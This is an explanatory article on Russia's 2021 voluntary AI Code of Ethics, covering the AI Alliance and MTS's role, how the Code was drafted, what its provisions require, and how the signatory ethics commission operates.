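# MTS AI and the Russian AI Alliance's 2021 Code of Ethics

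## MTS, the AI Alliance and how the Code was written

The AI Code of Ethics is a voluntary set of principles for civilian artificial intelligence in Russia. Companies, universities and research institutes first signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021. The AI Alliance, an industry association, wrote it with the Economic Development Ministry and the government's Analytical Center. The Alliance has six founders: the state-controlled bank Sber, the search company Yandex, the oil company Gazprom Neft, the internet group VK, the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF) and the telecom group MTS.

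MTS (Mobile TeleSystems PJSC) belongs to the Alliance and signed the Code. It is less certain whether its artificial intelligence subsidiary, MTS AI, ever signed.

### MTS and its AI subsidiary

MTS is Russia's largest mobile operator. At the end of 2020 it had 78.5 million subscribers in the country, about 31% of the market, according to *OUR MARKETS*, a chapter of its annual report. It also ran 5,200 shops, a bank, a cloud business, a television arm and an esports club. AI was another of the services that operators were adding because, according to the chapter, the phone market was saturated and their revenue was stagnating.

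MTS's Artificial Intelligence Center has operated since 2017. A listing on a company-data site, *Contacts, activities, address, websites, branches ООО "МТС ИИ"*, gives 24 September 2019 as the registration date of MTS Center for Artificial Intelligence LLC, the company behind the MTS AI name. An aggregator is not the best authority, but the date fits the rest of the chronology and explains why either 2017 or 2019 could be taken as the founding year.

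The center worked on language processing, voice recognition and computer vision, partly to improve MTS's services and partly to sell products for customer service, medicine and law. In 2020 MTS opened a speech laboratory at Skolkovo, the technology park near Moscow. That October the company's vice president for artificial intelligence, Alexander Khanin, joined the management board, according to MTS's *2020 Highlights*.

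MTS AI was also investing internationally by the month before the signing. Henni (2021), in *Russian Mobile Operator MTS to Invest $100M in Global AI*, described its new $100 million fund for AI startups around the world and an accompanying accelerator backed by a Californian partner, Plug and Play. MTS AI had already invested $10 million in Kneron, a San Diego chip maker, and received exclusive rights to distribute Kneron's chips in Russia. MTS AI's own developers were building chatbots and voice bots for call centres, and machine vision tools for businesses.

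MTS AI's language models came after the Code. In 2023, www1.ru's *MTS AI to start testing its neural network in Russia* (2023) reported that MTS AI was preparing to test one in customer service, where it would search a business's knowledge base and extract data from telephone conversations. In December 2024 MTS (2024) set out a plan to merge its IT businesses under the brand MTS Web Services, or MWS. On 16 April 2025 MTS (2025) announced that it had completed the main phase, with MTS AI and its Cotype language model inside the new company. By 3 June the unit was called MWS AI, the name used in TASS's *MTS unveils AI assistant functioning as search engine*, though the exact day of the change is unclear.

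### The AI Alliance

Herman Gref, chief executive of Sberbank (now Sber), announced the Alliance on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, the bank's annual conference. According to TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, he named the six members and said the Economic Development Ministry would be in charge of the subject for the government, with Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov as the companies' partner. He also said the consortium was open to firms of any size.

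The six signed a founding agreement at the same conference. Their declared goal was a leading position in world AI markets, according to TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance*, and they planned to work together on the rules for driverless transport. EWDN, a news site, listed a broader founding aim of helping to establish new regulations. So the companies intended to take part in rule-making from the start, a year before anyone asked them for a code of ethics.

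According to the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gref and the minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, also co-chaired the ministry's subcommittee on AI. These close ties between the ministry and the companies are relevant to the later complaint that large companies shaped the rules to suit themselves.

The Alliance became a legal association in 2020. The AI Alliance's *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020), a press release of 1 December, describes its council's first meeting after that. Education took up most of the agenda: an international AI contest for children, teaching modules for schools, and proposals for university courses. Regulation was one item among several. MTS's experts ran the Alliance's work on data, which meant devising common methods for describing, collecting and labelling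 the reference datasets that developers use to train and test algorithms. The release defines the association's mission as becoming the center of AI development in Russia and securing technological leadership for the country and the member companies, and it does not mention ethics.

Membership lists from 2019 and 2020 include Mail.ru Group, which appears as VK in later lists because it changed its name on 12 October 2021, two weeks before the signing. Henni called MTS AI a co-founder of the Alliance, but MTS's annual report and the Alliance's own lists, which are more reliable, name its parent company, MTS, instead.

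### Why a code and not a law

In December 2020 President Vladimir Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for artificial intelligence. He stressed that professionals and businesses should help form the principles, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. Writing a code was therefore a presidential assignment, although joining it was voluntary.

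A code of this kind is soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce. Principles, guidelines, certification schemes and technical standards can also be soft law. Soft law is quicker to write and easier to revise than a statute, and it commits nobody to a rule that the technology may soon make obsolete.

That was roughly the argument in Moscow in 2021. Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues (2021), in *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, wrote that existing rules fall short when a new technology spreads quickly, but that laws legislators pass without studying it properly may hold back progress. In their view, states were not ready for harsh legislation and lists of principles alone had not prevented harm, so a code was the compromise. They were arguing as insiders, since they work at MGIMO, the Moscow diplomatic university, which signed the Code.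 They could also point to similar efforts abroad, citing a count by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, who found 634 soft-law programmes for AI over two decades, about 90% of them from 2016 to 2019. Codes of conduct and professional guidelines made up only about 4% of the total, but China had published a national code of AI ethics on 25 September 2021, a month before Russia.

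The state also had a commercial motive. At the signing, Tatyana Matveeva, who headed the presidential department for information technology, said the Code would help Russian developers take their products to international markets, according to HSE University, another signatory. That was relevant in October 2021 to a company like MTS AI, which had American partners and a fund for foreign startups.

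The AI Alliance's slide deck *AI Ethics Code* gives businesses several reasons to join: a stronger reputation as a reliable developer, more customer confidence, access to a professional community, and a way to communicate their position to the state through self-regulation. The MGIMO Centre for AI's *ТРАЕКТОРИИ РАЗВИТИЯ ДИСКУССИЙ ОБ ЭТИКЕ В ОБЛАСТИ ИСКУССТВЕННОГО ИНТЕЛЛЕКТА* ("Trajectories of the discussions on AI ethics") says more bluntly that developers wanted an approach that put people first without strictly limiting the technology's development.

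Ruslan Ibragimov, a lawyer who took part in the drafting for HSE University, expected the Code's provisions to become part of technical standards and eventually law, and nobody involved presented soft law as a permanent substitute for legislation. If Ibragimov was right, a company that helped write the voluntary rules was also getting an early say in the binding ones, which may have mattered more to the founders than the benefit to their reputation.

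### The drafting

The Alliance worked on the Code through 2021. Accounts differ slightly on who wrote it. TASS named the Alliance, the Analytical Center and the Economic Development Ministry as joint authors. In its own announcement, the Alliance called itself the developer and listed the ministry, the Analytical Center and the Presidential Administration among the bodies that had supported it. If the ministry co-wrote the Code, the result is closer to unenforced government policy than to ordinary self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules with official encouragement. There is a good case for describing it as closer to government policy, since the president had ordered the Code.

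Drafts then went to expert and public discussions. The Alliance named three hosts: Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation; the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament; and the Civic Chamber, a consultative body of civil society representatives. The Alliance did not give dates for the discussions or describe any changes that resulted. Abramova and colleagues wrote of a year of preparation and a search for compromise between the state, academics and business, but did not say what the sides had disagreed about.

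The number of people involved is uncertain. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said at the signing that about 500 experts had taken part in developing the Code. According to the Alliance's slide deck, more than 1,000 experts discussed it. Both figures could be correct if the larger one includes everyone who attended a hearing, but neither comes with a list of names.

MTS's own contribution to the text is even less clear. Its chief executive, Vyacheslav Nikolaev, said that MTS was "happy to share our expertise in establishing the Russian Code of Ethics". Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank went further, saying that his bank had contributed considerably. No published account of the drafting connects MTS or MTS AI with any passage of the Code. MTS may have helped with the passages on data quality, since it ran the Alliance's data work.

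### What MTS had already said about AI ethics

MTS (2021) set out its own position on artificial intelligence in a short clause of its code of conduct for suppliers. MTS undertakes to act reasonably and transparently and to comply with security standards when developing and introducing AI, and it expects the same of its suppliers. A supplier that develops AI for or with MTS must guarantee that the technology conforms to "internationally recognized ethical standards", and nobody may use the results for unethical or unlawful purposes.

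The clause is three sentences long, in a document mostly about matters such as bribery, conflicts of interest and fair competition. It does not name the international standards it refers to, so a supplier would have trouble knowing what it had guaranteed. The clause is firmer than the Code in one respect, because a supplier that does business with MTS accepts the document's terms for itself and its subcontractors, and MTS can hold it to them. The supplier code is dated 2021 without a month, so it may not predate the October signing.

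Ibragimov, Suragina and Churilova (2021) made a fuller argument that August in *Этика и регулирование искусственного интеллекта* ("Ethics and the regulation of artificial intelligence"), published in the law journal *Zakon*. They treated ethics as a product of human and social evolution and proposed regulating AI with ethics, law and technical standards together, using different tools for different ethical problems. They expected such a system to increase trust in AI while staying flexible enough not to obstruct innovation, which is very close to the reasoning behind the Code.

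It is doubtful that the article represents MTS's position. Its first author is the same Ibragimov who took part in the drafting, and HSE University introduced him in October 2021 as its own Director of Legal Research. The MTS vice president for corporate and legal affairs who joined the management board in October 2020 was Alexey Barsegyan. Ibragimov or his co-authors may still have held posts at MTS, but none is confirmed, so the article is more reliable evidence of the views of people around the drafting than of the company's views.

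### The signing, and whether MTS AI signed

The ceremony took place on 26 October 2021 at the Moscow offices of the news agency TASS, during a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of the Presidential Administration, attended. Nikolaev represented MTS in the plenary session. Besides the six Alliance members, the first signatories included the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, the telecom operator Rostelecom, the security software company InfoWatch, the property website Cian and a group of universities and research institutes. TASS added that the Code would become part of the government's federal project on AI and its strategy for the information society.

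MTS almost certainly signed the Code. Reports from the day include it, as does the AI Alliance's *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ* ("Signatories of the AI Code of Ethics"), an early register of about 100 organisations. MTS is the fourth entry in the register, listed with the legal name of its parent, PJSC MTS. A year later, the AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* left MTS out of a short list of early signatories.

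MTS AI is not in that register. VisionLabs, a face recognition company that MTS AI bought for around $100 million, is listed under its own legal name. VisionLabs may have signed before the purchase, so its entry does not prove that MTS expected each subsidiary to join separately. The register is undated and has grown a great deal since, so MTS AI could have joined later.

In *Compliance and Business Ethics*, an undated page on MTS AI's website, the chief executive states that the subsidiary follows the principles of the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics, and names human-centred development, non-discrimination, data security, the identification of AI and respect for free will. This does not establish whether MTS AI signed the Code, since a company can follow its principles without signing it. When MTS AI signed a separate declaration on generative AI in its own name, which Russian companies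 and universities adopted on 13 March 2024, it published a news item naming the executive who had signed, Dmitry Markov.

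## What the Code asks of those who sign it

The Code has two parts. One contains six principles in 23 numbered provisions, and the other explains whom they are for and how an organisation joins. The English text of October 2021, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, begins by limiting the Code to AI systems "used exclusively for civil (not military) purposes" and to ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not already cover.

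Taken literally, "exclusively" leaves out any product that has both civilian and military customers, even when a hospital is using it. Under the other limit, the Code covers less whenever parliament legislates on AI. It can also cover more, because the preamble allows more detailed documents for particular industries. The AI Alliance's draft for education calls for a procedure to judge whether an AI system is useful, effective and ethically acceptable in teaching.

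### Who counts as an AI Actor

The Code is for "AI Actors", the people and organisations, including foreign ones, that take part in the life cycle of an AI system in Russia or in relation to people there. The 2021 definition lists developers, customers, suppliers of data, experts who evaluate systems, manufacturers, owners and operators of systems, those who write regulations and standards for AI, and anyone else whose actions could affect what a system does. MTS fits several of these categories. Kneron, the Californian chip maker in which MTS AI invested, would probably fit the definition too, at least for systems running in Russia. But only those who join agree to follow the Code, so fitting the definition places no obligation on Kneron.

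The list includes only people and organisations. According to the business newspaper Kommersant (2021), participants at the forum where companies signed the Code concluded that there was little point in discussing the ethics of AI itself while no system had an "inner self" that makes choices. For the time being, they would discuss the ethics of developers and users.

Yakov Somov, the director of the education project Lektorium, argued that a startup should ignore ethics, seek profit and leave ethical questions to the state and big corporations. Alexander Khanin of MTS disagreed. He thought that no startup could reach a high valuation without basic ethics in its "DNA". Provision 2.2 of the Code is closer to Khanin's view. Under it, each AI Actor's responsibility should match the possible damage, its role in the system's life cycle and its real influence on the outcome. This might give a small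 supplier less responsibility than the corporation using its product, but not exempt it.

### How strongly the provisions bind

The AI Alliance states on its website that the Code is nonbinding. Even provisions that use "must" are "recommendations" that signatories agree to follow, though the verbs still show which provisions are firmer than others.

The 2021 English text seems to have four grades of obligation: "must", "should", "are encouraged to" and "can". But the AI Alliance's Russian text uses a single word, *dolzhny*, for both "must" and most uses of "should". The table sorts the provisions by their main verb.

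| Russian verb | English verb in 2021 | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| *dolzhny* (must, should) | must | Compliance with the law (1.3), data security (2.6), use for the stated purpose (4.1) |
| *dolzhny* | should | Human-centred approach (1.1), free will (1.2), non-discrimination (1.4), risk-based approach (2.1), responsible attitude (2.2), precautions (2.3), no harm (2.4), information security (2.7), human responsibility (3.2), stimulating AI development (4.2) |
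| *sleduet* (should, ought to) | should | Human supervision (3.1) |
| *rekomenduetsya* (it is recommended) | are encouraged to | Risk assessment (1.5), telling people they are dealing with AI (2.5), "strong" AI (2.9), professional competence (5.2), cooperation (5.3), information for users (6.1), public awareness (6.2) |
| *rekomenduetsya* | should | Fair comparisons between systems (5.1) |
| *mogut* (can, may) | can | Voluntary certification (2.8) |

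The Russian text uses the same verb for obeying the law and checking for discrimination, though an English reader could easily conclude that obeying the law is the firmer duty. Two of the three provisions with "must" as their main verb, 1.3 and 2.6, largely repeat what the law already requires, which is odd because the Code is supposed to cover only what the law does not.

The Code distinguishes obligations (*dolzhny*) from recommendations (*rekomenduetsya*) in both Russian and English. Eight of the 23 provisions are mainly recommendations, including all those under principles 5 and 6. Principle 6 has "maximum transparency and truthfulness" in its heading, but a company that told users nothing about its system's limits would be ignoring only a recommendation.

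The 2021 translation is also stronger than the original in several places. In the English, companies "should" monitor risks over the long term (1.5), which is a recommendation in the Russian. The English also says they "must" inform users about information security rules (2.7), while the Russian says they should help to inform them. The Russian text of 3.2 clearly says that a person must always answer for all the consequences of AI, but the translator lost part of that sentence.

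Ruslan Ibragimov thought the voluntary rules could gain legal force without a new statute. He told Kommersant that the more companies sign and apply the Code, the more confidently one can speak of a business custom, which is a source of law in Russia. The newspaper identified him as MTS's vice president for government and public relations, so his August 2021 article on AI ethics is better evidence of thinking inside MTS than his title at HSE University would suggest.

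### Protections for people

Principle 1 gives priority to the interests and rights of human beings "collectively and as individuals". According to Kommersant, Alexander Krainov, who heads AI development at Yandex, said the drafters added the protection of each individual because a dominant company cannot accept an algorithm that mistreats even a very small group. He argued that the company should stop using such an algorithm however much it helps everyone else. None of the five provisions under the principle requires a company to do so.

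Under provision 1.4, AI Actors should verify that the algorithms and data they use to group or classify people do not *intentionally* discriminate. The provision also recommends, less strongly, creating tools that detect and prevent discrimination by race, nationality, gender, political views, religion, age, social and economic status or information about private life.

The stronger verb therefore applies to the problem that is probably rarer, since algorithms often discriminate without anyone intending it. Krainov warned at the forum that a name or phone number in the training data can reveal a person's nationality, and that a model may adapt to it without the developer noticing. *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), edited by Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank for the Commission that admits signatories, describes an American algorithm for predicting how much medical care patients would need.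 Its developers assumed that equal spending meant equal need. An audit of nearly 50,000 patients' records found that the algorithm tended to give black patients lower risk scores, though nothing in the code favoured white patients. A company with an algorithm like this could satisfy the firmer half of 1.4. The case is also hard to reconcile with the book's claim that bias comes solely from training data, since the developers' assumption caused the error.

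The provision ends with an exception. If a company explicitly declares that its system treats groups of users differently on the basis of such characteristics, this does not count as discrimination. The exception may be meant for ordinary practices such as age limits on films or discounts for pensioners, but it covers the whole list, including race and religion. The company needs no good reason for the difference in treatment and can choose where to declare it. This is a strange way to define discrimination, because declaring an unfair rule does not make it fair, though the law and the Code's general commitment to human rights would still rule out the worst uses.

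The provisions on risk assessment (1.5) are all recommendations. They encourage companies to assess a system's social consequences and its effects on human rights at different stages, including when assembling datasets. For critical systems, the Code welcomes assessment by a neutral third party or an official body "in special cases", provided that it does not harm the system's performance or security and that it protects the developer's intellectual property and trade secrets. A developer could easily cite one of these conditions to refuse an outside assessment. The Code contains no method for assessing risk, although 2.1 recommends developing one.

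Provision 2.4 comes closest to a ban. Under it, AI Actors should not allow the use of AI to harm people's life, health or property, or the environment. Any use of a system "capable of purposefully causing harm" is unacceptable, starting with its design. The scope of this is unclear. If the capability alone is enough, the ban covers a large part of the industry, since somebody could use almost any delivery robot to hurt a person on purpose, but it covers very few civilian products if the system itself must have a harmful purpose. Accidents are a more likely danger, and they fall under 2.3, which covers morally unacceptable consequences that an AI Actor can reasonably foresee.

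The Code recommends, but does not require, telling people that they are dealing with AI when the interaction affects their rights or critical areas of their lives (2.5). Kommersant overstated this when it wrote that disclosure was "necessary" in those cases. The Commission says on the AI Alliance's website that disclosure is desirable but should not be a universal requirement. A statute could have given users firmer rights, but Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Digital Development removed provisions on user rights from a bill on supporting AI on 25 June 2026.

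Under 3.1, people should supervise every AI system, to an extent that depends on its purpose. For example, a company could record important human decisions or log what the system does. People should also be able to cancel or prevent socially and legally significant decisions by the system, "where reasonably applicable".

The provision on human responsibility (3.2) has no such qualification. AI Actors should not hand moral choices over to a machine or make it responsible for the results. However, the "person" who answers for an AI system can be a legal entity, so a company can take the blame without any individual doing so. Officials like to cite this provision. In a lecture that the broadcaster RT reported on 14 September 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko said that responsibility for decisions based on AI's recommendations must remain with a human, and he presented this as an extract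 from the AI Alliance's Code. It is a fair paraphrase, but the sentence is not in the 2021 text.

### "Strong" AI, competition and tradition

Provision 2.9 concerns "strong" AI, which the Code equates with universal AI and does not define further. People at the forum used the term for a system that could think and make its own choices. Kommersant reported that their forecasts for its arrival ranged from seven years to several decades. Alexander Osadchuk, a research chief at the Defence Ministry, wanted "guaranteed control" over such work so that nobody would miss the moment when strong AI appeared. Sergey Izrailit of the Skolkovo Foundation doubted that people could explain right and wrong to a truly intelligent machine, since interpreting even the Code takes a great deal of common sense.

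The Code recommends that companies cooperate on identifying ways of creating strong AI and preventing the threats it may carry, and states that the use of strong AI "should be under the control of the state". The 2021 English version of this recommendation is misleading because it seems to encourage companies to look for ways to build strong AI together. The Russian text recommends that they identify and verify *information* about such methods, which is closer to monitoring.

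State control is unusual in a voluntary code for businesses. Signatories cannot put anything under state control, and their signatures place no duty on any ministry. The sentence also covers only the use of strong AI, although the provision's title refers to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses the new capability to improve itself again. This could happen in a laboratory before anyone put the system to use. As a statement of what the industry would accept from a future law, though, the sentence is surprisingly generous to the government.

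Principle 5 places the interests of AI development above "the interests of competition". Under its provisions, developers would compare their systems honestly, maintain their professional skills and warn each other about critical vulnerabilities. Kommersant read the principle mainly as a call for this kind of cooperation. The heading could be read as permission for large companies to cooperate at their customers' expense, but provision 5.1 gives fair competition as its purpose, and signatories must still obey competition law under 1.3. Provision 5.3 also recommends compatible systems, more available data, hackathons, school Olympiads and better conditions for Russian investors. Much of this is industrial policy and has little to do with ethics.

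Provision 1.1 gives human rights and freedoms the greatest value, but it also lists other values that AI should respect, including moral, spiritual and cultural values, linguistic diversity, and the traditions and foundations of nations, peoples and social groups. Some of this is easy to apply. For example, an official from Tatarstan told the forum that the republic was introducing services in two languages. Conflicts between a group's traditions and the freedom of one of its members are harder. The priority of individual rights suggests what a developer should do, but the Code does not work through any such case. The standard is also low, since a technology need only "promote or not hinder" people's ability to realise their potential.

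### The later international edition

Foreign organisations have also joined the Code, and the AI Alliance has produced an English edition that suits them better. The 2021 text twice required AI Actors to take "national priorities" into account, once when making decisions that matter to society and once when encouraging AI development. The later English edition drops both references. In provision 5.3, it also replaces the "national school" of AI development with an international one and no longer describes the investors and research centres as Russian.

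The definition of an AI Actor is no longer tied to Russian territory. A general reference to national legislation and international treaties has replaced the list of Russian documents behind the Code, which included the Constitution, the AI strategy and the National Security Strategy. This changes what a signatory promises, because 2.6 requires it to follow its own country's law on personal data, and those laws vary greatly in strictness.

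Several other changes correct the translation. Fair comparisons and long-term monitoring of risks are recommendations again, as in Russian, and the sentence on human responsibility has its missing part restored. Section 2.9 regains the word "information" and now refers to "general" AI instead of "strong" AI. One change makes the English firmer by describing harmful uses as "prohibited" instead of "unacceptable", the word used in 2021, but it adds no penalty.

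The editors kept most of the unusual provisions. Foreign signatories still agree to preserve traditions, put AI development ahead of competition and accept state control of general AI. Dividing users into groups still does not count as discrimination if the segmentation is declared.

### An illustration: a voice assistant for complaints

Suppose a mobile operator has signed the Code and uses a voice assistant to answer complaints. This example is invented and does not describe any MTS product. The assistant decides whether to offer a refund and sorts customers into groups by age, tariff and payment history. A customer's group determines how long they wait for a human and how much compensation the assistant can offer.

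The operator first has to decide whether to tell callers that they are talking to a machine. Under 2.5, it judges for itself whether a call might affect the caller's rights, as a dispute over a large bill might and a question about a weak signal probably would not. *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* is more specific, saying that the assistant should not pretend to be human and should answer honestly if a caller asks. But the operator could put its general notice in the user agreement or on a page of frequently asked questions. For customer service, the book leaves disclosure to the company's goals and the context, after citing a Sberbank study in which 62% of respondents trusted AI chatbots. The study is weak support for this, since people can trust chatbots and still want to know when they are talking to one.

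The White Paper includes two approaches to telling people that they are talking to a machine. If users ask, Yandex's assistant Alice tells them that a neural network generates its answers, according to its product director. Konstantin Vorontsov, a professor at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, would have a chatbot warn people at the start that it is a machine without emotions, desires or intentions.

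The caller should also be able to end the conversation. Letting the caller hang up would be enough, because Provision 2.5 does not require the operator to offer a human instead.

The sorting comes under 1.4. The operator should verify that its customer groups are not intentionally discriminatory. The exception for declared segmentation applies if the operator announces that customers over 70 go straight to a human, which most people would approve of. It would also apply if the operator announced that customers with low incomes wait longer. If the model learns by itself to put people with certain surnames at the back of the queue, the discrimination is unintentional, and the Code only recommends that the operator look for it. Telecom companies hold their customers' names and phone numbers, the data Krainov warned about.

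Alexander Tormasov, the rector of Innopolis University, suggested a more demanding approach at the forum, according to Kommersant. Developers would back up any claim that a technology was ethical with a series of tests. Different people would write, run and update the tests, and a special commission would judge whether the results were acceptable. His example was a loan algorithm whose decisions did not depend on gender or nationality. A similar test would suit the complaints line, but the Code does not require one.

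Under 2.6, which covers recordings of the calls, the operator must obey personal data law and use high-quality, representative data. The second duty could matter to callers with regional accents if the assistant was trained mainly on Muscovites' speech, though the operator decides what is representative. Under 4.1, the operator must use the assistant for its stated purpose. If that purpose is handling complaints, the operator should not use the recordings to judge whether customers deserve a loan from its bank, but the operator wrote the statement of purpose and could have made it broader.

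When the assistant refuses a refund, the operator is responsible for the decision and cannot blame the software (3.2). The recommendation to define each participant's responsibility gives the operator a reason to settle in advance what its supplier is responsible for. A human should be able to overturn the refusal if it is legally significant and human review is "reasonably applicable" (3.1). *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* likewise treats the right to challenge an AI decision as fundamental but not universal. It advises a dissatisfied user to start with the company's support service, which in this case is the voice assistant. After that, the caller could try an arbitration body or the company's ethics commission, if it has one.

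## How signatories and the ethics commission carry out the Code

The Code leaves many decisions to its signatories, so its effect depends largely on who applies it inside each company and whether anyone outside checks. Each signatory should appoint an AI ethics officer to apply the Code internally. The Commission, which began work in 2022, admits signatories, issues recommendations and is responsible for monitoring how well the Code works.

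### Joining the Code

To sign the Code, an organisation applies to the AI Alliance by post, by email or through a form on the Alliance's website. Under the second edition of the Alliance's regulation on the Commission, dated May 2022, the applicant becomes a signatory when the Commission approves it by a simple majority. The Commission can refer a doubtful case to a meeting of all the ethics officers. The regulation sets no criteria for admission, and an applicant does not have to describe its AI systems or show that it already follows any of the Code's principles.

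The Alliance also acts as the Commission's secretariat and keeps the public register. It should publish the details of each new signatory and its ethics officer within one working day. The register it published in October 2025 lists only organisations' names, so a customer with a complaint cannot use it to find the ethics officer.

A signatory can leave on request. The Commission can also propose expelling an organisation for breaking the Code, though no such case is publicly known. The Commission does not consider how government bodies, courts or the central bank apply the Code, so it would not review a ministry's use of AI to assess benefit claims, for example.

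A clause in the second part of the Code says that others may take an organisation's membership and compliance into account when they provide support measures or deal with it in other ways. A government agency could favour signatories when awarding grants, and a company could do so when choosing suppliers, but neither has to. Kommersant's *Review* (2021) described this as a future possibility, and it is unclear how often it has happened since. Signing is likely to matter more than compliance, because an agency can quickly look up a name in the register, while checking whether the organisation follows the Code would take much more work.

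### The AI ethics officer

Signatories should appoint an officer within two months of joining, preferably when they join. They can also set up an internal ethics commission for difficult cases. Kommersant reported that Sberbank, Yandex and the software company ABBYY already had their own AI ethics rules, and that Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank described the bank's AI ethics committee as one of its most difficult committees.

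Under the Commission's regulation, the officer introduces the Code in the organisation, represents the organisation at meetings and passes on the Commission's decisions. The AI Alliance's 2023 draft model rules would give the officer a much bigger job. The officer would train staff, monitor AI systems from design to operation, run a complaints channel and report to management at least once a year. Departments would have to give the officer any necessary information except state and commercial secrets. This exception is large because a company could easily regard its training data and test results as commercial secrets.

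The officer could also report a probable breach by the employer to the Commission. This may be the system's strongest safeguard, because few outsiders can see how a company trains or tests its models. But the officer is an employee, and management can remove him or her early. A drafters' note recommends an employment contract that protects officers from disciplinary action for informing the Commission. Officers who cannot do their job, for instance because of a conflict of interest, should notify the company and the Commission and step down. Companies can adapt the model rules as they like, and it is unclear how many have adopted them.

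### How many organisations have signed

On the day of the signing, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko promised that more than 100 organisations from government, business and science would join by the end of 2021, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021). About 30 had joined by late November. The Alliance probably missed the target, because it was still adding signatories in groups of 10 to 20 at ceremonies in 2022. The later totals come mainly from the Commission's page on the AI Alliance's website.

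| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 30 |
| 2023 | more than 200 |
| Mid-2024 | more than 400 |
| 18 September 2024 | 820 |
| Mid-2025 | more than 900 |
| April 2026 | 1,294 |

The total doubled in 2024 because 423 organisations signed at the International Technology Congress, according to a September announcement by the government's National Center for AI Development. The AI Alliance counted more than 80 foreign signatories after 33 organisations from 22 countries joined, apparently in June 2025. No total later than April 2026 seems to be public.

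These figures are hard to check. The register of October 2025 ends at number 453, about half of what the Alliance was claiming by then. It may leave out the foreign signatories and the 423 organisations from the congress, which would explain most of the gap. A few organisations appear twice, including Rosatom's technical academy. The register also counts related companies separately, such as Sber and its medical subsidiary SberMedII, or MTS and VisionLabs.

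The number of signatories is good evidence that the Alliance can recruit, but weak evidence that anyone has changed their conduct. Gazprom, Russian Railways and the online retailer Ozon have signed, as have a puppet theatre and a planetarium in Volgograd, and each adds one to the total.

MGIMO AI Centre's *Assessment of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence* describes a survey of 80 small and medium-sized IT companies in and around Moscow, in which 49% were unfamiliar with the Code and 82.5% budgeted nothing for ethics. According to its *Round table discussion on the presentation of the report* (2024), the centre presented the results on 18 November 2024, two months after the mass signing. The researchers found companies partly through industry events and personal contacts, which probably favoured well-connected firms, so the Code may be even less familiar to small companies in general.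 The budget figure is harder to interpret, since a firm can test its product for bias as part of ordinary engineering without calling it ethics.

### The Commission's members and powers

The signatories' ethics officers elect the Commission and its chair for two-year terms, with no limit on re-election. The Commission must have an odd number of members, at least seven, and balance members from business with members from science and civil society. In April 2026 the chair was Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, and the members included people from Yandex, several universities and MTS's competitor VimpelCom. The last known election was in July 2024, so their terms should have ended in the summer of 2026.

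Sberbank is prominent in the Commission's daily work too. Sofia Fokina, the Commission's executive secretary in 2024, also worked at the bank. The Alliance's best-known member has therefore had an employee in a central role at the body responsible for monitoring it.

The Commission should meet at least once a quarter. It can set up working groups, propose changes to the law and ask signatories for information, which their ethics officers should provide unless it is confidential. If an officer repeatedly fails to do so without good reason, or misses more than two meetings, the secretariat can ask the company to appoint someone else. Under its regulation, the Commission cannot inspect a company's systems or force the company to hand over documents.

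Anyone can send the Commission a question or an example of unethical AI use through its website, and the Commission promises to respond. This could reveal problems that a company's own officer has missed or kept quiet about. The site has a section for the most important questions and answers, but the published answers cover general topics, such as whether people can trust information from generative AI.

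Seven working groups were operating by April 2026. Three were in the Commission's original plans and cover methods for assessing risk, best practices, and how effectively signatories carry out the Code. The other four cover medicine, education, justice and journalism.

Russia has also established an Advisory Council on Ethics in AI, which includes representatives of "traditional religions", a term that in Russia usually means Orthodox Christianity, Islam, Judaism and Buddhism. The Commission's regulation already provided for a Supervisory Council of officials, businesses, experts and religious representatives, which would receive the Commission's annual report and any proposals to expel signatories. It is unclear whether the Advisory Council has taken over the Supervisory Council's role or what it can decide.

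### Recommendations and other publications

The Commission's recommendations are voluntary, like the Code, but some are much more specific. In 2023, for example, it released the first version of a recommendation on self-driving cars and the "trolley problem", the question of whom a car should protect when it cannot avoid a collision.

That September it issued guidelines for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which films or products to show each user. *The Commission for the Implementation of the Code of Ethics* (AI Alliance, 2023) named Andrey Rego of MTS and Alexey Byrdin of the Internet Video Association as leaders of the group that wrote them. Both represented businesses with an interest in the subject, since MTS sells television, and online video services depend heavily on recommendations. They would have known the practical problems well, but they also had a reason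 to avoid expensive rules.

The most detailed recommendations concern the transparency of algorithms. According to the AI Alliance's *Recommendations of the Commission on the Implementation of the Code of Ethics* (2024), developers should disclose information when they first tell the public about an algorithm, when new results significantly change the likely consequences of using it, and when a potential customer is considering it.

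The first disclosure should explain in simple words what the developer trained the algorithm to do. As far as commercial rights allow, it should also describe the training data, the measure that the algorithm optimises and the machine learning methods. It should then list the known defects of the data and the algorithm, the developer's own test results, and the kinds of cases that the algorithm handles better or worse than average. For a face recognition system, this would include how often it wrongly matches two different people, how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person, and whose faces cause the most errors.

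A customer could learn far more from such a document than from the Code's general recommendation to provide reliable information. Developers should also keep old versions available, so that they cannot quietly remove an embarrassing result. The Commission considers it unethical to deliberately hinder consumers from discovering defects in the data or algorithms, but publishing nothing might not count as hindering them, since the initial disclosure is voluntary.

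Another set of recommendations covers digital imitations of living, dead or invented people. The AI Alliance's summary distinguishes deepfakes from digital copies and related concepts, and calls for dignity, privacy, transparency and consent to both creating and using a copy. Consent is simplest when a living actor licenses their voice. If someone died without giving consent, another person has to decide for them.

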